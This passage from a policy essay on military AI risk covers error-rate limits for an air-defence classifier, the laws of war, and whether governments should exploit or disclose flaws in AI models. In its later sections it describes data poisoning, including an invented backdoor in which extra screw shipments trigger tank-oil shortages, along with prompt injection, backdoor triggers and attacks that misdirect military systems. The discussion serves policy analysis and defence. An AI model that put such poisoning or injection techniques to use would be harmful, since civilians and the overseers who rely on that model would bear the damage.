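But the rating could easily be too low, because officials rate the residual risk on the assumption that the safeguards work as intended. In the air-defence example, they would assume that operators catch 99% of wrong flags. During an attack the operators caught only 90%, and a tenfold rise in missed errors could move the risk into a higher category. The ministry would get a more realistic rating if it assumed that the most important safeguard had failed, and then checked whether the same person should still be the one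 to approve the system.

### Two British limits that disagree

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published numerical limits for industrial risks in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards a risk of death below about 1 in a million a year as "broadly acceptable", and one above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public. It also proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

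Suppose the country with the flight classifier has 10 million people and each wrongful engagement kills 150. The average person's risk of death is then

0.073 × 150 / 10,000,000 ≈ 1.1 in a million a year

| British limit | Level set | Air-defence example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to one person, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Slightly above |
| Risk to one person, intolerable | 1 in 10,000 a year | About 90 times below |
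| Accident that kills 50 or more, intolerable | 1 in 5,000 a year | 365 times above |

The limits give different results because only the individual risk depends on the size of the population. If the country had 100 million people and the same number of flights, the average person's risk would fall by 90%, but just as many airliners would come down. The disaster limit reflects a judgement that 150 deaths at once do more damage than 150 separate deaths, for example because they destroy public trust or could start a war.

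An average also understates the risk to people who fly often. Each flight carries a 1 in 10 million risk of a wrongful engagement, so someone who takes 100 flights a year has a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the "broadly acceptable" level, while a person who never flies has almost no risk.

The uncertainty about attacks makes little difference here. The system fails the disaster test even if nobody attacks it, because the risk of a disaster is already 365 times the limit. Adding the highest plausible figure for attacks raises that to about 715 times the limit, and raises the individual risk to about 2 in a million.

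To pass, the system would have to cause 365 times fewer wrongful engagements. If the improvement came entirely from the classifier, its error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 36 million. Testing couldn't confirm this in any useful time, because even with no errors it would take about 110 million flights, or 150 years of traffic, to reach 95% confidence. The designers would need a second, independent safeguard, such as a rule against firing on any aircraft following its filed flight plan.

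British practice is to reduce risks that fall between "broadly acceptable" and "intolerable" until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024) explains that this lets an employer weigh a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The ministry's rules also require staff to refer foreseeable risks to life up the chain of command. British transport officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million. By that measure, a change that halved the classifier's 11 expected deaths a year would be worth about £11 million annually, and HSE expects employers to spend more than that.

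### Why the limits may not fit a war

HSE wrote its disaster limit for a single industrial site. The regulator can close a chemical plant, and its neighbours lose little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But if air defences save 200 lives a year in a country under missile attack, switching them off to prevent 11 expected deaths would leave civilians much worse off.

An industrial limit also assumes that the chance of an accident is fairly steady, which it isn't in wartime.

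These are good reasons not to apply the industrial limit during an attack, but they don't justify ignoring it in peacetime, when the same system tracks the same airliners and has few missiles to stop. A government could require the strict limit in peacetime and meet it by making the weapons impossible to fire without several human approvals. In a war it could relax the approval requirement and protect most of the people at risk by grounding civil flights. In January 2020 Iran did not close its airspace after launching missiles at American forces in Iraq. Within hours its air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

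Fixed limits are still useful as a warning. If officials want to accept a risk hundreds of times above what Britain would allow at a chemical plant, they should have to explain which benefit of the system justifies it.

### The cost of waiting

The central claim of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 is that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning that a system doesn't quite do what its developers intended. In a speech about the strategy quoted by Hindustan Times, Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". An enemy with faster tools could kill soldiers or win a war while the Pentagon was still reviewing new systems, and the older systems they would replace have their own weaknesses.

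There is evidence that the forms are a problem. CSET's *Outpaced*, a study of military software approval, finds that more than a decade of reform has barely changed the first half of the process, which takes the most time. If so, the Pentagon may be able to save months without shortening the tests.

Human Rights Watch wants governments to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have put safeguards in place. It argues that armies already use systems before anyone can test them reliably, and that withdrawing a bad system later is no substitute for testing it first, because people will have been exposed to it. Battlefield data from one war may also be a poor guide to how a system will behave in another.

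Whether waiting costs civilian lives depends on whether the new system is safer than the old one. Suppose an older air-defence system causes 0.146 wrongful engagements a year and the new classifier would halve that. Six months of extra testing would then cost

0.5 × (0.146 − 0.073) = 0.0365 wrongful engagements

or between five and six expected deaths. Suppose also that testers would find 80% of serious hidden weaknesses, and that each one they missed would bring down an airliner. The testing would save lives on balance if the chance of such a weakness was above 0.0365 / 0.8, or about 4.6%. If the new system was no safer than the old one, the wait would cost civilians nothing, although it might still cost soldiers.

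People who argue for speed rarely publish the error rates needed for this comparison. The British rules require evidence that is closer to what is needed. When AI replaces an existing method, officials must consider whether the old performance targets are still good enough, and teams may have to show that the new system is at least equivalent overall.

The case for adopting a new system quickly is strongest in a war, when the old one is visibly failing and commanders can withdraw its replacement fast. It was weaker before the war with Iran, which the United States planned and started. A general ban would block software that only looks for mistakes in a target list, as Maven now does. Such software could prevent strikes like the one on Minab, so any pause should allow it.

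### What the laws of war require

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify their targets, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. If two targets offer a similar military advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians less. They must give effective warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

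"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the duty varies with the situation. A commander with hours to decide and a recent satellite image has to do more than one whose troops are under fire. The duty to cancel also matters for software design, because cancelling an attack can save lives only if someone has the information and time to notice the mistake before the missile lands.

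Human Rights Watch argues that these rules assume attackers can foresee how their tools will behave, so an army can't comply if it uses a system it doesn't understand well enough. This argument is persuasive for a weapon that picks its own targets, but less so for a decision-support system if people verify each target from other evidence, because the attack then doesn't depend on the model being right. The treaty's Article 36 requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that only advises.

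Article 58 requires each party to a conflict, as far as feasible, to move civilians under its control away from military targets, avoid placing such targets in or near densely populated areas, and take other precautions needed to protect those civilians. Running targeting software in a city's commercial data centre is hard to reconcile with these duties if a remote site would do. But the duties cover only people under a party's control, so they offer less protection when one country's armed forces rent computers in another.

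More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Britain, Ukraine, Russia and China. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Much of it applies to them anyway as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists the main duties in both articles as customary law. The US government has disputed the committee's methods, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions in attack and defence.

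An authorising official's approval doesn't satisfy any of these duties, because it covers a system in general and the law applies to each attack. A commander who bombs a school can't defend the strike by saying that someone accepted a 3% error rate in the target database.

### American policy on civilian harm

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in its operations and respond better when it occurs. An instruction in December 2023 turned much of the plan into standing policy, and by then Congress had written a centre for civilian protection into law. The plan also appears to have affected how engineers design weapons. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023), a conference talk, linked the plan to the 2023 changes to the safety standard.

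The written policy depended on people to carry it out, and Hegseth's cuts removed most of them. A defence secretary can make such cuts without repealing anything. Congress can create a centre by law, but it is much harder to make commanders ask for its advice, as the planning of the Minab strike showed.

An authorising official may accept a tool's weaknesses on the assumption that a civilian-harm team will check its targets. If the department later removes that team, the residual risk rises even though the software has not changed. Such a cut should trigger a new approval, as a change of model can.

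### Who speaks for the civilians

Under the American instruction, every system has a representative for its users but none for the people it could harm. Everyone who must take part in the approval works for the government, and most work for the organisation that will use the system.

In Britain, each major defence organisation has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each organisation's board must give the second permanent secretary a yearly statement, with evidence, that the organisation is using AI ethically. This arrangement leaves a better record than a single signature would, but the officers still belong to the organisations they oversee.

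Outsiders can read the general policy in Part 1 of JSP 936, but an ethics website that Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, helped create describes Part 2, the risk assessment toolkit for applying the policy, as unavailable to the public. Even the ministry's own ethics panel had a limited part in writing the policy. At a meeting in May 2024, officials asked the panel for advice on putting Part 1 into practice, not for comments on the text, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024).

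Elected politicians are the main outside check. British ministers answer to Parliament, and committees of the US Congress can see secret documents and refuse funding. But politicians have less reason to protect foreigners than their own citizens, and courts seldom help foreign victims because a claimant would usually need records that the government keeps secret. Human Rights Watch wants governments to create accessible ways for people harmed by military AI to seek redress, which would at least let victims be heard afterward.

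Some of the secrecy is necessary, but a government could disclose that the system wrongly flags 1 civil flight in 100,000 on an ordinary day, who accepted that figure, and what limit they used. An enemy would gain very little from those facts. The government could still keep the results of its red-team attacks secret.

For the secret part, a government could give a reviewer from outside the organisation full access and the job of arguing for the people exposed, including foreigners. Letting the reviewer refer the decision to a more senior official would be enough to stop a programme manager from settling the matter alone. The reviewer wouldn't need a veto, which might let one person block an urgent defence. The protection would still be weak if the organisation chose the reviewer or decided which evidence to show.

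## Should a government exploit the weaknesses it finds or have them fixed?

Governments look for weaknesses in machine learning models partly to defend their own systems and partly to attack an enemy's. These aims conflict when both sides use the same model. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a widely used chatbot can tell the developer, who may be able to fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it against an enemy. Keeping it secret leaves civilians in the agency's own country exposed to anyone else who finds it. The United States and Britain have procedures for making this choice about software flaws, but those procedures are poorly suited to models.

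The choice between exploiting a weakness and fixing it already arises in practice. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases, according to Homeland Security Newswire. An American agency that knew how to mislead such a model might protect the bases by keeping the weakness secret, but that would leave an American hospital using the same model exposed to it.

### How two governments decide about software

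In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked computers around the world, including some at about a third of England's hospital trusts. It spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly exploited for years before someone stole and published the agency's tools. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In November, amid concern about attacks using lost American hacking tools, the White House published its rules for handling such flaws (The Washington Times, 2017).

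The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the rules for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests at stake. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it for review. The NSA keeps the records, and an Equities Review Board under the National Security Council runs the process, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). The board includes departments with civilian duties, such as the Treasury, as well as intelligence agencies. Its members consider how many people rely on the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying or police work. The default is to disclose the flaw unless there is an overriding interest in using it.

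Every year the board reviews each flaw it has kept secret. In fiscal year 2023 American agencies disclosed 39 flaws, 10 of which they had reviewed in an earlier year, so officials sometimes disclose a flaw they once kept secret. The government did not publish how many it was still keeping.

GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, runs Britain's process. A technical panel and an equity board consider each flaw, and a committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises on cases the board passes up, according to Tech Monitor. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, from IPCO, the watchdog for British surveillance powers, explains that GCHQ starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. To keep a flaw secret, GCHQ needs a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. In one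 public case, the NCSC told Microsoft about a major flaw, Lawfare reports.

The head of the NCSC, a defensive agency, makes the final decision, according to SecurityWeek. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also spies, and a committee reported "unresolved tensions" over that arrangement. The NCSC replies that if it were separate, the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. That is a good reason to involve defenders in the decision, but it doesn't show that GCHQ keeps the right flaws secret.

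IPCO has had a legal basis for checking those decisions since December 2022. On its first visits, in 2019, it saw evidence of careful decisions about individual flaws but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing their combined risk. If an agency keeps 20 flaws secret and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks that year is 64%.

### When disclosure makes people safer

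Suppose an enemy has a 10% chance each year of finding a flaw that an agency has kept. Over five years, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Suppose also that if the agency publishes the flaw, every enemy learns of it at once, and that the developer's fix stops a share e of the attacks. Then

expected harm if kept = 0.41 × full harm

expected harm if published = (1 − e) × full harm

Publishing a flaw would cut the expected harm from 41% of the full amount to 10% if a software patch stops 90% of attacks, but would raise it to 80% if retraining a model stops only 20%. Publication makes civilians safer only if the fix stops more than 59% of attacks.

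Reporting a flaw privately to the developer avoids most of the danger of publishing it. The developer can warn customers to limit what the model may do, without telling the public how the attack works. A flaw that nobody can fix is therefore usually still worth reporting, even though publishing it may be a mistake.

Keeping a flaw secret is also less useful if enemies find it sooner. The network equipment maker Cisco used advanced AI models to review 1.8 billion lines of code in eight weeks instead of an estimated eight years, according to Mayer Brown's *Eight Years To Eight Weeks*. If similar tools gave an enemy a 40% chance each year of finding the flaw, the chance over five years would be 92%, and publishing it would be safer even if the fix stopped only 10% of attacks. Cisco was examining ordinary software, but Google DeepMind's swarms of attacking agents suggest that automated searches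 can find prompt injections quickly too.

### Where models don't fit

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) divides the weaknesses of generative AI into 31 classes. Most differ fundamentally from software flaws, often because they come from the training data or the way a model learns. An equities board that asks whether the vendor can issue a patch will therefore often find that there is no good one. CSET's *Securing AI* predicts that users will have to do more to protect themselves because suppliers can't secure their models. A hospital, for example, would have to decide for itself how far to restrict its AI assistant.

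It is also hard to tell who is exposed. A doctored picture that fools one classifier often fools others, so a board that considered a single product could badly underestimate the danger. But fine-tuning makes each copy of a model slightly different, and CSET finds that a flaw may exist in only one user's version. An agency would have to try its attack on many models to learn how many share the flaw. CSET also describes attacks on models as brittle, with high failure rates. This makes a flaw less useful to keep secret, since the enemy's next update may break the attack.

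A government that wants a flaw fixed must also work out whom to tell. One company may have trained a hospital's model, another may have fine-tuned it, and a third may have built the product around it. If the model is open, anyone can download it, so nobody has a complete list of users. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, describes the reporting of such flaws as largely ad hoc and proposes a structured process like the one for software.

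Neither government appears to have said publicly that its equities process covers models. The American charter applies to "information systems and technologies", which is broad enough to include them, and agencies may already be submitting such flaws in secret. But the charter excludes the misuse of a product's available features and the discovery that a product has no security features by design. An official who wanted to keep a prompt injection secret could argue that either exclusion applies, because a model that follows instructions in a document is working much as its developers built it. A backdoor planted in a model would be harder to exclude.

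Dempsey and Grotto's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford University working paper, recommends that federal cybersecurity policies expressly address AI vulnerabilities. A short amendment naming models and training data could do this for the equities process. Other recent steps have not settled how to handle these vulnerabilities. The NCSC has published a framework that provides a common vocabulary for describing attacks on machine learning, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, but it doesn't set a rule about disclosure. The Mayer Brown discussion also mentions an American "AI vulnerability clearinghouse", but in the context of using AI to find software flaws, so the clearinghouse may not handle flaws in models.

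### The case for attacking an enemy's models

The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* explains that attacking a model often takes less expertise and money than building one. The Forge's *Understanding Adversarial AI*, an Australian defence article, describes how states and other groups could use weaknesses in models to impede, blind or misdirect military systems.

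Lohn invents an example of how poisoned data could do this. A manufacturer's software learns from past demand how many parts to send to each place. An attacker plants a pattern in the manufacturer's records so that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, only half the usual amount of tank oil goes to Syria the next month. The attacker can then cause an oil shortage by having extra screws shipped. If it worked, this would slow the tanks without anyone bombing a depot, which is a serious argument for this kind of attack.

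An attack can also be useful if the enemy only suspects it. Commanders who fear manipulation may second-guess or ignore a system that is working correctly, according to Wavell Room, a British military site. Lohn adds that the ability to attack such systems might help prevent an enemy from fielding dangerous AI weapons.

No American or Chinese official is known to have claimed publicly that their country poisoned the other's military data, so public debate is about what such attacks could do. The benefits of exploiting weaknesses may also be limited. Zhang and colleagues found that many attacks designed to hide objects are impractical in the field, and an agency that keeps a flaw secret for years may never get to use it.

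Some successful attacks would endanger civilians. An enemy drone that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher may fire at the bus, whereas one that fails to recognise a real launcher may fly on. Attacks that hide real targets are therefore much safer for bystanders than attacks that create false ones.

### Lohn's case for restraint

Lohn doubts that the benefits of attacking AI will often outweigh the drawbacks. The United States is among the countries best placed to gain from AI, so it has the most to lose if attacks on AI become normal. He suggests that it could encourage other countries to refrain from such attacks by refraining itself. Even if states keep attacking each other's military models in wartime, he thinks they may benefit from setting clearer limits on attacks against civilian systems and critical infrastructure. He also worries that a government that attacks AI could alienate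 the researchers it wants to hire and the public that relies on the technology.

The argument about having the most to lose is the strongest of these, and it is probably stronger now that the Pentagon depends on commercial models. The recruitment argument looks weaker than it did in 2020, since several leading companies have dropped their bans on military work, though their staff may disagree with that decision. One country's restraint does little to protect its civilians if others don't follow, and Lohn accepts that norms alone won't solve the problem. But a country can refuse to attack civilian systems while still allowing some attacks on an enemy's weapons.

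An agency could decide never to exploit a flaw it finds and still fail to report it, which would leave civilians exposed for no military gain.

### Poison that spreads

Corrupted data can harm people the attacker never meant to reach, because civilians use many of the commercial and public sources that decision-support systems draw on. Homeland Security Newswire argues that a military that poisons an enemy's data only to fool a targeting system could also cause economic losses, harm to civilians and possibly escalation.

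Suppose a navy plants false reports that a port has closed, hoping to mislead the enemy's planning software. Insurers and shipping companies may read the same reports, and food ships may go elsewhere. The navy's own analysts may also collect the reports and, if they don't know about the secret operation, mistake them for independent evidence that the port has closed.

How far the harm from planted data spreads depends on where the attacker puts it and what it contains. A false record in a closed military database can mislead only the people and software that use it. False claims on public websites can reach many models and affect their answers to ordinary questions. A backdoor may spread just as widely but harm fewer people because it acts only when its trigger appears, although the attacker can't be sure that nobody else will find the trigger.

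Errors in even a closed database can harm civilians, as the outdated label on the school in Minab showed. There is no public case of a military's poisoned data spreading to civilians through shared sources. Such spread is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it would happen or how much damage it would do.

### Two studies of escalation

A government that exploits a flaw in an enemy's model also has to consider how the enemy will react. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for Britain's foreign ministry, examines how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability. A related RAND study, *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by force, for instance by striking first.

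The researchers analysed five scenarios involving attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure. They concluded that such attacks may shift the balance from defence towards offence, and so may favour the side that strikes first or hardest. They also found that Britain's defences become less credible to allies and enemies if its AI merely looks vulnerable. Scenarios help identify ways a crisis could go wrong, but they can't show how likely each one is.

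The most worrying finding is that an attacker trying to disrupt only conventional operations might accidentally disable communications that nuclear forces also use, and the victim might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike.

Another danger is that the victim may not be able to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, or know who is responsible. RAND warns that this becomes harder as more groups become able to carry out such attacks. Suppose an early-warning model has a 2% chance of malfunctioning in a given week and a 0.1% chance of suffering a successful attack. If it fails, the chance that an attack was the cause is about 0.1/2.1, or 5%. In a crisis, officials might raise their estimate of the weekly chance of a successful attack to 2%. They would then put the chance that an attack caused the same failure at 50%, without any new evidence from the failure itself.

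The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, written with the office of NATO's chief scientist, concludes that the vulnerabilities of military AI are similar in kind to existing cyber risks but differ in their consequences. Once NATO's forces depend on AI, an attack on data, models or computers could affect their ability to see, decide and act. The paper considers people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, since an enemy can trick them and they may lose skills as they hand tasks to machines.

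This does not necessarily contradict Alhajjar and colleagues, who find most AI weaknesses fundamentally different from software flaws. They classify weaknesses by technical cause, while the Atlantic Council is concerned with how an enemy could attack the whole system, including by spying, jamming and bombing. The technical difference matters much more to an equities board that needs to know whether a patch will work than to a government whose early-warning system has just failed.

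The Atlantic Council drew on an off-the-record workshop in Washington, where participants considered an imaginary attack by swarms of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They regarded a nuclear explosion set off to disable electronics as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable. This was one scenario discussed from NATO's side, so it is weak evidence about how Russia would see the same choices.

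Both studies warn that interference is hard to distinguish from failure, which can lead to miscalculation. Both want armed forces to have fallback options and governments to make clear what they would treat as escalation, but they differ in emphasis. RAND treats attacks on AI as a strategic risk that deserves its own diplomacy. The Atlantic Council expects escalation to depend on the targets, damage and casualties, whether or not a weapon uses AI, and finds that military AI alone doesn't make nuclear use more likely.

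### Which limits could anyone check?

*AI and International Security* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), discusses confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reduce mistrust. These have historically included verification, military constraints and exchanges of information. RAND's proposals include red lines and communication channels with rivals. Some forms of these would be much easier to check than others.

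| Possible limit | What a rival could check |
|---|---|
| A communication channel for AI incidents | Whether the other side answers, including in regular tests |
| No attacks on hospitals or power grids | Visible damage, if investigators can identify the cause and the attacker |
| No interference with nuclear command systems | Very little, because the victim would keep most of the evidence secret |
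| No poisoning of training data | Almost nothing while a backdoor stays inactive |
| Reporting flaws to developers by default | Published totals, but not the flaws that an agency hides |

A ban on poisoning is especially hard to verify because the evidence may be in secret data, and an attacker can conceal its role by working through public websites. Counting weapons doesn't help, since a prompt injection may be a single sentence. States could still agree to such a ban, and an exposed violation would hurt the violator politically, but neither side could safely rely on the ban.

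A communication channel is the easiest to check because both sides take part. If a model fails during a crisis, one government can ask the other whether it caused the failure before deciding how to respond. The other may lie, and neither will want to reveal how its systems work. The channel would be more useful if engineers on each side had already agreed what evidence to preserve after a failure, such as the model's inputs and the record of its last update.

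Limits on keeping flaws secret are easier to check within a country than between countries. A watchdog with full access, such as Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), can compare the flaws an agency found with those it reported. It could also examine flaws in machine learning models and ask whether the agency had warned the people exposed when no patch existed.
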